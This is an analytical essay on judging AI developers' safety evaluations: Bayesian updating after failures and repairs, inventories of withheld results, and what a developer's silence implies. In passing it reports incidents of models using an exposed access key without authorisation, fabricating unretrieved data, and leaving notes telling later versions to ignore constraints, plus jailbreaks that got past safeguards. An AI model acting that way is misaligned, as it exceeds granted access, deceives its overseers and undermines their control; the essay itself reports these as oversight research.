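Some safety engineers want any failure to reduce confidence immediately, even where standard Bayesian counting would hardly react. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a rule of this kind for systems already in operation. Subjective logic divides a total of 1 between belief in a claim, disbelief and uncertainty. With r favourable observations, s violations and a constant W, usually 2, the shares are:

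belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

They demonstrate the rule on a simulated driving system that detects traffic cones. For every ten frames of video, a monitor counts the violations, which are frames in which the detector missed at least half of the cones. The rule first adds the new observations to the old ones, then moves some belief to disbelief. The amount moved grows with the share of violations among the ten frames and is zero if there were none.

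The beta distribution from the previous section only adds the counts, so belief in the claim can rise even when the results include a violation. Suppose the overseer starts with Beta(8, 2) for the rate at which frames are free of violations, so the mean is 80%. Nine good frames and one violation raise the mean to 17/20, or 85%, because the overseer expected two violations in ten frames. Herd and Heinemann designed their second step so that a violation can't increase belief in the claim.

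Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, object to subjective logic's models of opinion, its rule for combining opinions and its link to beta distributions. They give the example of an opinion with belief 0.10, disbelief 0.40 and uncertainty 0.50, which places the probability of the claim between 0.10 and 0.60. Someone who needs a single probability to make a decision has to choose how to divide the uncertainty, and that choice acts as a prior. An even split gives 0.35, while assigning a third of the uncertainty to the claim gives 0.27.

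The better argument for staying with Bayes is that a Bayesian can already react sharply to a failure when there is reason to. In the running example, a single failure after four passes lowers the probability of safety from 92.9% to 56.6%. The beta update was mild because it concerned a long-run rate, and one violation is weak evidence about such a rate. An overseer who fears that the system has changed can include a probability of change in the model. Herd and Heinemann describe a Bayesian alternative by Denney and Pai, which they consider complementary to their own approach. Denney and Pai use counts from operation to update the priors and then recalculate the risk for the whole system.

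Their own rule also makes the final belief depend on the order of events, because a late violation converts more accumulated belief than an early one. That is reasonable for an alarm that prompts an operator to investigate, but an overseer shouldn't read the resulting number as the probability that a model is safe. The rule also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, so it doesn't solve the problem of dependence.

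### How people react to successes and failures

People who update by intuition tend to change their beliefs too little. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. In each trial, participants chose whether to rely on the assistant, learned whether it was right, and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. They also carried beliefs over from one task to the next, although the assistant's accuracy differed between tasks.

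The experiment concerned accuracy on everyday tasks, not safety, and no participant judged a system card. If overseers reacted the same way, a failure in the running example would lower their probability that the model is safe from 50% to about 30%, when it should fall to 9.1%.

The "half as far" figure averages very different reactions. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the changes in reported belief were exactly zero. The slope comparing actual with Bayesian changes was 0.494 overall but 0.949 among the reports that changed. Selecting only those reports favours large changes, so the higher slope doesn't show that people are good Bayesians whenever they pay attention. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly without changing their answer on the response scale. Biswas and colleagues therefore call the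 comparison descriptive. The Bayesian benchmark also depends on how firmly participants held their first beliefs, and in 216 of the 720 blocks of trials the researchers assumed a standard value for this instead of estimating it from the participant's own answers.

An overseer can guard against both kinds of slow updating by writing down the likelihood ratios for a pass and a failure before seeing the result.

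### After a repair

When a developer changes the model or its safeguards in response to a failure, the changed system is a new one. Earlier evaluation results apply to it only to the extent that the overseer can identify what the change did not affect.

Suppose the invented model fails its first evaluation, which leaves a 9.1% probability that it is safe. The developer then retrains it. The overseer thinks the retraining had an even chance of making an unsafe model safe and no chance of making a safe one unsafe. The probability that the retrained model is safe is therefore 9.1% plus half of 90.9%, or 54.5%. If it passes a fresh evaluation with the usual error rates, the probability rises to 69.5%. Multiplying the odds after the failure by 1.9 without accounting for the repair would give only 16%.

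A developer's own announcement that the repair worked is weaker evidence. Suppose the developer checks mainly the cases it already knows about, and so would announce success after 95% of successful repairs and 80% of unsuccessful ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.19, and the probability rises only from 54.5% to 58.8%. A retest that reuses the prompts that exposed the problem has the same weakness, since the developer may have fixed little beyond the model's responses to those prompts.

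Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied how far an old system's record can support claims about its replacement. They start from the assessor's confidence, c, that the new system is no worse than the old one. If the old system's failure rate is p, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new one before testing is:

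1 − (1 − p)c

If a model has a known harm rate of one in 1,000 and an overseer is 90% confident that an update made it no worse, the upper bound on the updated model's chance of doing harm is about 10%. This is because the worst case assigns the remaining 10% of doubt to a model that always does harm. The old record is therefore of little use until the updated model is tested. If that model then completes 300 clean trials, the same worst-case reasoning lowers the bound to about one in 880.

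Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain of the improvement. Suppose an old model was equally likely to have a harm rate of one in ten or of zero. With that prior, 300 clean trials make it almost certain that the rate is zero. But if the repair reduced the worse rate from one in ten to one in 300, a harmful version of the new model would often pass the test, and after 300 clean trials there is still a 27% chance that the model is harmful, even though it is certainly no worse than the old one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to other common claims, such as that a system is "proven in use".

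Developers also apply results from one configuration of a model to another. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with more computation for each answer. It tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could change the risk. It skipped one set of hacking challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale. That inference is sound because more computation is unlikely to remove an ability, but a low capability score for GPT-5.5 would be a much weaker guide to Pro.

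The retest is missing in the case of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model's protections against misuse for cyberattacks and found a general way past them, which worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak verified in separate campaigns by outside testers.

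Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is mostly right, but OpenAI's report deserves some weight because outsiders carried out the attacks and the company disclosed that the institute's check was incomplete. Still, blocking the attacks found in those campaigns is weaker evidence than resisting a new attempt by the team that had already broken the safeguards. The institute's finding applies to the earlier configuration, and the commentary accepts that the updated safeguards may be robust. An overseer should give the final version a higher probability of safety than the version that failed, but a lower one than a successful retest would have justified.

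### Whether the public is using the tested version

A successful retest is useful only if the developer then serves the version that passed. Developers can change a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), its classifiers or the model itself while keeping the name customers see. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could detect such changes at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

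| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Measured safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of identifiers that customers can use to select one fixed version | 5 |
| A safety report that names the fixed version tested | 1 |
| A public way to match a model's response to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

Anthropic was the only company that named the tested version, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 uses family names, although customers can select dated versions, so a reader can't tell which one produced the results. DeepSeek kept the same name through ten documented releases over nineteen months.

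One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence for it. The study covers what companies make public, so it doesn't show that any of them secretly replaced a tested model with a less safe one. Some companies do publish notice of changes. For instance, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But customers still have to trust the company's account of what it is running.

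The overseer can account for the chance that the public is using a materially different version from the one tested. Suppose four independent passes raise the probability that the tested version is safe from 50% to 92.9%. If there is a 20% chance that the public is using a different version, for which the overseer has only the 50% prior, the probability that the model in use is safe is 0.8 × 92.9% + 0.2 × 50%, or 84.3%.

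Outsiders could reduce the doubt by testing the public version themselves, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict or could plausibly restrict benchmarking. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already offers a technical remedy by labeling each version with a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who records the code can later check that Replicate is still serving exactly the same version.

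## Finding out which results were not published

The calculations so far assumed that the overseer knew which evaluations the developer had run. The 92.9% probability of safety after four passes, for example, assumes that the developer ran only those four. If it ran ten and published four, the other six could be passes it left out to save space or failures it chose not to report. The system card would look the same either way, so the overseer needs a count of the evaluations from a source other than the published results.

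### Building a test inventory

A test inventory is the overseer's list of the evaluations that someone has run, or has probably run, on the model. Each test has one row, and the rows come from four kinds of source.

The overseer starts with the developer's safety framework, the policy in which the company commits to testing for certain dangerous abilities and says what it will do if it finds them. The overseer lists each promised evaluation as a row in a table. Some companies publish no promises to list. In its December 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

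The overseer can next compare the new system card with the developer's earlier ones. If a test appeared in the last card but not in the new one, the developer may have dropped it because models had reached the top of the scale, or because the new score was bad. The overseer should also save every edition of a card, since developers revise them. The changelog in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) shows that, five days after the card's original date, results were corrected for four tests, including one on self-harm and one on honesty. It names the tests, but a reader needs the first edition to see whether the scores rose or fell.

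Competitors' reports show which tests are normal for similar models. If three leading companies publish results from a virology test, a fourth has probably run one too, or has a reason not to. This is only an expectation, so the overseer should list such tests separately from those the developer has promised or mentioned.

Finally, outside bodies sometimes disclose that they have tested a model. Microsoft, which resells Grok 4 through its cloud service, tells customers that its own evaluations found the model less aligned than others it offers there, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, but it does not give the scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares its testing with the developer's own reporting for the reader. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it notes that the developer published no results on agent security, meaning whether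 instructions hidden in an email or document can hijack a model that is acting for a user.

The overseer then marks each row as published, known to be withheld, or unknown. A result is known to be withheld if nobody has released it, for whatever reason, but someone in a position to know says the test was run. A row is unknown if the overseer can't tell whether a result exists, which will be true of most rows for most models. If a developer says it did not run a test, the overseer should record that separately, because there is no result to withhold.

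Each row also needs the model version and the safeguards in place during the test, because a result for one configuration can't replace a missing result for another. Even a careful inventory will be incomplete, since a developer can run internal tests that none of the four sources mention.

A gap in the inventory shows that reporting is incomplete. To show that the developer chose what to publish based on the results, the overseer needs further evidence, such as a leaked score, a later publication, or a rule that ties publication to the score.

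### Releases with no safety results

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted how often nine large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, publish any safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the totals for 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and nine of those 31 had a result published at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

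Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counted a release as having safety results only if there was a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements that a company had tested a model didn't count, and neither did a result for a main model when the release was another size or version of it. If a developer publishes results only for its largest model and releases nine smaller versions with it, only one of the ten releases counts. The total also includes 116 research models alongside 741 meant for products. The 3.6% is therefore a fair measure of how often an outsider can check a given release, but it makes the developers look less open than a count of model families would. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because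 the companies name versions and sizes differently.

The firm gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published cards for some of their major models, but nobody has applied the same rule to every small variant they release. We therefore can't tell from the count how much less the Chinese companies disclose.

The record also doesn't show that the companies chose what to publish based on the results. They may have run tests privately, and DeepSeek says in general terms that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but outsiders don't know the unpublished scores. DeepSeek has also published an unfavorable result. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the company's technical papers show a jailbreaking rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The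 record supports the conclusion that reporting is very incomplete, and an overseer should mark most of these rows as unknown.

### Results that existed at launch

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a system card. A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, had denied that it did no testing. He wrote that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no details of the results. That statement moved a row of the inventory from unknown to known to be withheld. xAI had also signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 that covered disclosing models' capabilities and the outcomes of risk assessments, so an overseer could have listed such tests before the launch.

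xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, six weeks after the release. It filled some rows and revealed others.

| Evaluation of Grok 4 | At launch | After the August card |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge and hacking ability | Known to be withheld | Published |
| Lying under pressure, with the honesty instruction | Unknown | Published |
| Lying under pressure, without it | Unknown | Known to be withheld |
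| Harmful agentic tasks, no jailbreak | Unknown | Published |
| Harmful agentic tasks, with a jailbreak | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cyberattack tests by a third party | Unknown | Known to be withheld |

For the third-party cyber tests, xAI reported only the conclusion that Grok 4 remained below the level of a human professional. It also stated that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, so an overseer need not count those results as missing.

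The card gives little support to the suspicion that xAI had withheld its results because they were bad, since it includes results that a company publishing only favourable ones would have left out. It reports that Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and that it completed 14% of harmful agentic tasks. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, against 22.1% for human experts.

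But the card doesn't show what xAI knew in July. After the launch, the company found that the model was searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, and changed the model's prompts. The August figures are for the versions available to customers by then, so the results for the model as first released are still missing.

Developers publish model cards late often enough that an overseer should record when each result came out. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that it still had no model card, despite the company's public commitments. xAI was late again with Grok 4.5, which went on sale on July 9, 2026 without a card, as Forkast reported. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed five days later. Until a card appears, the overseer has nothing to judge the model by, but if the card then contains unfavourable figures, the likelier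 explanation for the delay is that the company released the model before finishing the paperwork.

### Results from only one side of the safeguards

A developer can test a model before or after adding safeguards such as refusal training, filters and a system prompt. Tests without safeguards show what the model can do if someone gets past the protections, while tests with them are closer to what an ordinary user encounters. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that either result can mislead on its own. They reviewed disclosures from leading developers and found that companies rarely evaluate both versions.

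The Grok 4.5 card lists scores of 80.4% for Grok 4.5 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing and exploiting known software flaws. The comparison can confuse readers because xAI ran its own model without the standard safeguards, whereas Opus refused every task. xAI notes the refusals in a footnote. The zero is good evidence about Anthropic's protections but no evidence about Opus's hacking ability.

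A developer may also run the same test without safeguards for one model card and with them for the next. xAI removed the safeguards when it measured Grok 4's hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry, but left the release safeguards on for Grok 4.5. The biology score rose only from 87% to 90.9%, but if the safeguards blocked any answers, the real increase in ability was larger.

xAI's own account implies that the missing figures for Grok 4's behaviour are worse than the published ones. It reports that adding instructions to the system prompt "sharply reduces rates of deception and political bias". It could know this only by measuring the model without them, yet the model card gives a single figure for each. A reader is misled as much as if xAI had picked the better score, but the company seems to have followed a rule that doesn't depend on the scores. It reports behaviour for the deployed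 version and dangerous capabilities for the version without safeguards, which normally gets the less reassuring capability score. The reporting is therefore incomplete in a way that predictably makes the model's behaviour look better. The missing deception rate matters most to an overseer who expects some users to override or get around the system prompt.

### Missing details of method

A developer may publish a score without the information a reader needs to interpret it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a standard for describing chemical and biological tests. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available.

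Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one of the three reports, 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met by any. The unmet criteria included giving an example question, describing in full how testers drew out the model's ability, and stating what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell whether any score would have led the developer to call the model unsafe.

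Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of that test.

OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on that virology test, which suggested no increase in risk. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later tested both models in their recommended format, which requires the full set of correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably hid the difference because both models were near the highest score it could measure.

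OpenAI named the format it used, and the test's makers published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so the choice can't have been a way to avoid a known result on the harder test. Each of the three reports also included useful details missing from the other two, which looks more like inconsistent reporting habits than an attempt to hide bad news. An overseer should give such scores less weight and enter the better version of the test, if there is one, as a separate row.

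### The best of many private variants

The strongest evidence of selection by result comes from a ranking of general quality, not safety. Chatbot Arena shows people two anonymous answers to a prompt, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, while Google had 10. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for images.

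Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours variants that were lucky in the voting, and the more variants a company tries, the luckier the winner is likely to be. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. In a real test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

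LMArena, which operates the arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use them. It also objected that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated that a company that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new people vote on the released model. The low estimate in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with the same objections, came from simulating identical submissions.

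That assumption explains much of the disagreement. If the variants are identical, a company that picks the top scorer is selecting only for luck. If they differ in quality, as they did in the researchers' simulation, part of the gain is real because the company finds and releases a better model. The operator is probably right that luck alone causes little distortion on its leaderboard. But the programmer and blogger Willison complained that the operator's first reply skipped the main issue, that companies could keep the scores of rejected variants unpublished. The operator's later response doesn't address this either. The operator promised only that, for a model chosen from more than ten variants, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

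The researchers never saw the private scores, so they couldn't show that Meta released its highest scorer. Several of them also work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Still, they established that companies ran many tests, knew the scores, and then chose one result to show outsiders. No other public case comes as close to proving that developers picked which results to publish based on the scores.

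An overseer should worry more about the same practice in safety testing, because no new votes arrive to correct a lucky score in a system card. When Anthropic reports the highest dangerous-capability score from several versions, the released model looks more dangerous, whereas a developer that reported the lowest rate of refusal failures among many versions would make its model look safer. The inventory should therefore record how many versions the developer tested, if anyone has disclosed the number.

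### Promises that change without notice

A developer can also remove a row from the inventory by withdrawing its promise to run the test. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared successive versions commitment by commitment. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

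Companies published accounts of eight revisions. For 252 of the 392 changes in those revisions, or 64%, the account didn't say what had happened to the commitment. In 134 of these cases, it did mention the general type of commitment, and excluding them lowers the figure to 30%. The accounts did slightly better on commitments about evidence, such as what to test and when, but still didn't say what had happened in 61% of those changes. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions.

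Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less open about these than about changes that strengthened commitments. On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings, and the weakenings went unidentified more often in seven of the eight revisions. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research relative to the rates of 2020 to 2024, "e.g. 2x". It dropped both the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI replaced its commitment to continued external research and government access with an optional provision about third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions this.

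The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model helped with the first round of coding, language models also checked that coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Counting by section of the document instead of by single commitment lowers the strict figure to 49%. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is more certain, because the totals changed by only a few points when two other models recoded a sample.

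Zhu's study shows that companies' disclosure of a change depends on whether it makes them look better, which is a reason to doubt that they choose which test results to publish without regard to the scores. The study covers promises, so it can't show that any company hid a test result. Zhu makes no claim about intent, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply champion the new measures. An overseer who lists only the tests promised in the current framework will miss those the developer has stopped promising. It is safer to go through every version, date each promise, and keep the withdrawn ones on the list as unknown.

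### Chosen incidents, evaluators and reports

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour it had seen in training or testing over the previous six months. In one, a model used an exposed access key without authorisation and then made up the data it had failed to retrieve. In another, a model wrote instructions into its task summaries telling later versions of itself to ignore normal constraints. According to the Turkish news site Anews, OpenAI described the six as an initial set and not a comprehensive account of known issues.

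OpenAI chose which incidents to publish, but because it chose bad news, the selection doesn't make its models look safer than they are. The six cases show that OpenAI's models can do these things, but not how often, because the list doesn't include the total number of cases examined. Anthropic's disclosure of its cyber incidents included the number of transcripts scanned, so a reader can estimate the rate. Without such a number, the overseer should not infer from a short list that incidents are rare, or judge a company that discloses six incidents to be worse than one that discloses none.

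Developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 9, 2026). On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Semafor gave no reason for the refusal.

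The test never took place, so there is no hidden result here. Anthropic couldn't have known what the British testers would find, though it might have had a view on how strict they would be. Refusing one outside reviewer while inviting another is weak evidence that the company was avoiding scrutiny. A pattern would be stronger evidence, such as developers repeatedly inviting evaluators who found little and turning away those who had broken their safeguards. An inventory that includes offers and refusals would reveal such a pattern over time.

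Governments withhold results as well. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources, and adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. If the report is right, the pause applied to good and bad results alike, so which results are missing would not depend on the scores. The public would still lose one of the few sources of results that developers don't control.

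In China, by contrast, the state research institute CAICT published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the institute's reported results are anonymous. Someone who uses one of the 15 models and knows only the totals can estimate a 2 in 15 (13%) chance that it is high risk. Publishing totals that include the failures avoids the bias of leaving them out, but a buyer still can't tell which models to avoid.

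### Legitimate reasons for withholding results

Developers have good reasons to keep some things back, and the overseer can weigh each one by asking how much it covers.

The most obvious reason to withhold a result is that it contains hazardous detail. A working jailbreak, or a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, could help an attacker. This justifies removing the transcript or the questions, but it seldom justifies hiding the score. For example, xAI disclosed no recipe when it reported that Grok 4 outperformed human experts at virology troubleshooting. Reed and colleagues point out that developers can usually redact a sample question and still show readers what kind of skill it tests. Under STREAM, a report can still earn credit for a detail it omits for security reasons if a third party has vouched for it.

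Keeping the questions secret can also protect the test. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well by recalling the answers. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing one example and keeping the rest private.

Trade secrets cover evaluation methods more than results. A company may have spent months working out which prompts and tools bring out a model's full ability, and competitors could copy them. It may also want to test an unreleased model under a false name, which Singh and colleagues accept as a valid reason for private testing on the arena. In both cases, the company can still publish the score once the model is on sale, or at least disclose how many variants it tried.

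Unfinished and invalid tests are harder for outsiders to judge. A fault in a test justifies leaving out the result, but not the fact that the test took place. If the developer stated that it ran the evaluation and discarded the result because of a specific error, an overseer would be able to record the test correctly and look for a rerun.

The best way to check any of these reasons is to ask whether the developer would have given it if the score had been good. An overseer can't observe that directly, but can look at how the developer reports comparable tests that its models pass. If it publishes those scores and cites security only for the missing tests, the explanation deserves less trust. If it withholds the same kind of detail whatever the result, the reason is probably genuine.

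## What a developer's silence implies

When a score is missing from the test inventory, the overseer still needs to estimate it. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly in markets where sellers know more about their products than buyers do. They first concluded that buyers should treat a seller's silence as the worst possible news.

### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that sellers who can prove their product's quality end up revealing it, even when it is poor.

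Suppose a safety test has five equally likely scores, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The developer knows its score, can publish it or stay silent, and wants the overseer's estimate to be as high as possible. If developers stayed silent whatever their score, the overseer would estimate 3, the average. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing. Once those developers publish, only developers with a 1, 2 or 3 stay silent, so the overseer's estimate for a silent developer drops to 2. A developer with a 3 then gains by publishing too.

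| Scores that developers still withhold | Overseer's estimate after silence | Scores now worth publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

A developer that scored 1 gains nothing by staying silent, because the overseer assumes that any silent developer scored 1. The overseer therefore learns every score. Economists call this unraveling, because the developers with the highest scores leave the silent group first, followed by those with the next highest, and so on down.

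Smith gives the proof for scores on a continuous scale in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. When a developer stays silent, the overseer estimates its score as the average for all silent developers. Unless they all have the same score, at least one of them is above that average and would do better by publishing, so a silent group with mixed scores can't last.

The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, note that their results would not change if senders could report a range containing the true value, because a sceptical reader assumes the least favourable value in the range. Such a reader would take xAI's statement that Grok 4's hacking ability was below a human professional's to mean that it was only just below.

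Unraveling requires that the developer has the result and that the overseer knows this. The overseer must also be able to verify what the developer publishes, publishing must cost the developer nothing, and readers must take silence as a sign of a bad result.

### How the premises fit AI evaluations

Outsiders seldom know for certain that a result exists, so most rows in a test inventory stay marked as unknown. Grok 4 became an exception when an adviser to xAI confirmed that the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities. By the unraveling argument, readers should then have assumed the worst about every result. The model card later showed bad results on virology, but assuming the worst about hacking would have been too pessimistic, probably because the silence was due partly to a late report and not only to bad scores.

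A developer's silence suggests bad findings only if the developer was also free to publish good ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses reviews by embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. One option it considers is telling the public that a review took place but not what the evaluators found. The public would then know that findings exist. But if the developer and the evaluators agreed beforehand to keep all findings confidential, the silence is no evidence that the findings were bad.

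The theory assumes that a developer can hide a result but can't misstate it. Smith suggests that an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit might enforce this. Outsiders can sometimes check a result by repeating the test on the public version of the model, but not if the questions are private or the developer tested a version without safeguards. If a developer that scored 2 could get away with claiming a 4, a published 4 would be weaker evidence, and a developer that really scored 4 would gain less by publishing it. Developers' freedom to choose their test methods is probably a bigger problem than invented results. For example, OpenAI's virology score for o3 was accurate, but the easier question format hid the model's lead over o1.

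Unraveling also depends on everyone agreeing which scores are good. That assumption is reasonable for a test of harmful behaviour but less reasonable for a test of dangerous capability, where a high score may attract customers and also alarm regulators. Smith describes related work on companies whose good news would provoke a rival or another party to act against them. In one such analysis, by Wagenhofer in 1990, the company discloses only moderate values in some outcomes. A developer in the same position might publish a middling hacking score but withhold a very high one, so an overseer couldn't assume that a missing score was low.

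### When the developer may have no result

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two explanations for why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their company's future earnings. In the one that became standard, investors don't know whether a manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed this explanation further.

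For AI evaluations, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with higher scores safer. The developer has a result with probability p, and a developer without one can't prove that it has none. Developers publish scores above some threshold T and withhold the rest. Silence then comes either from developers with no result, whose models would average 0.5, or from developers hiding a score below T, which average T/2. The overseer weights the two averages by how common each case is:

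estimate after silence = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × T × T/2] / [(1 − p) + p × T]

A developer whose score is exactly T does equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so T must equal this estimate. Solving the equation gives:

T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If p is 0.75, the square root of 1 − p is 0.5 and developers withhold scores below one third. If p is 0.96, it is 0.2 and they withhold scores below one sixth.

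| Chance that the developer has a result | Threshold, and overseer's estimate after silence | How often developers are silent | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As developers become more likely to have tested their models, silence becomes rarer and the estimate after it falls. Kartik and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of scores, a higher p lowers this estimate when the publishing threshold is held fixed. For example, if developers withhold every score below one third and p rises from 0.75 to 0.96, the estimate drops from one third to about 0.20. Developers with scores between 0.20 and one third then do better by publishing, which lowers the estimate further. This repeats until the estimate settles at one sixth.

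So the same blank in two inventories can deserve very different treatment. If a small company has promised no tests and may not have run any, its silence should barely lower the overseer's estimate. If a large developer has promised the test in its safety framework and published it for its last three models, p is close to 1 and the overseer should expect a poor score. A blank in the first week after a release may only mean that the tests are unfinished, but that explanation becomes less likely with every month.

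The estimate in the table is the lowest that any disclosure policy could justify, given p, according to a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that Smith reports. With evenly spread scores and a 75% chance that a result exists, an overseer can't defend an estimate below one third, however little they trust the developer. An overseer who assumes the worst possible score for every unknown row is in effect claiming that the developer certainly ran the test.

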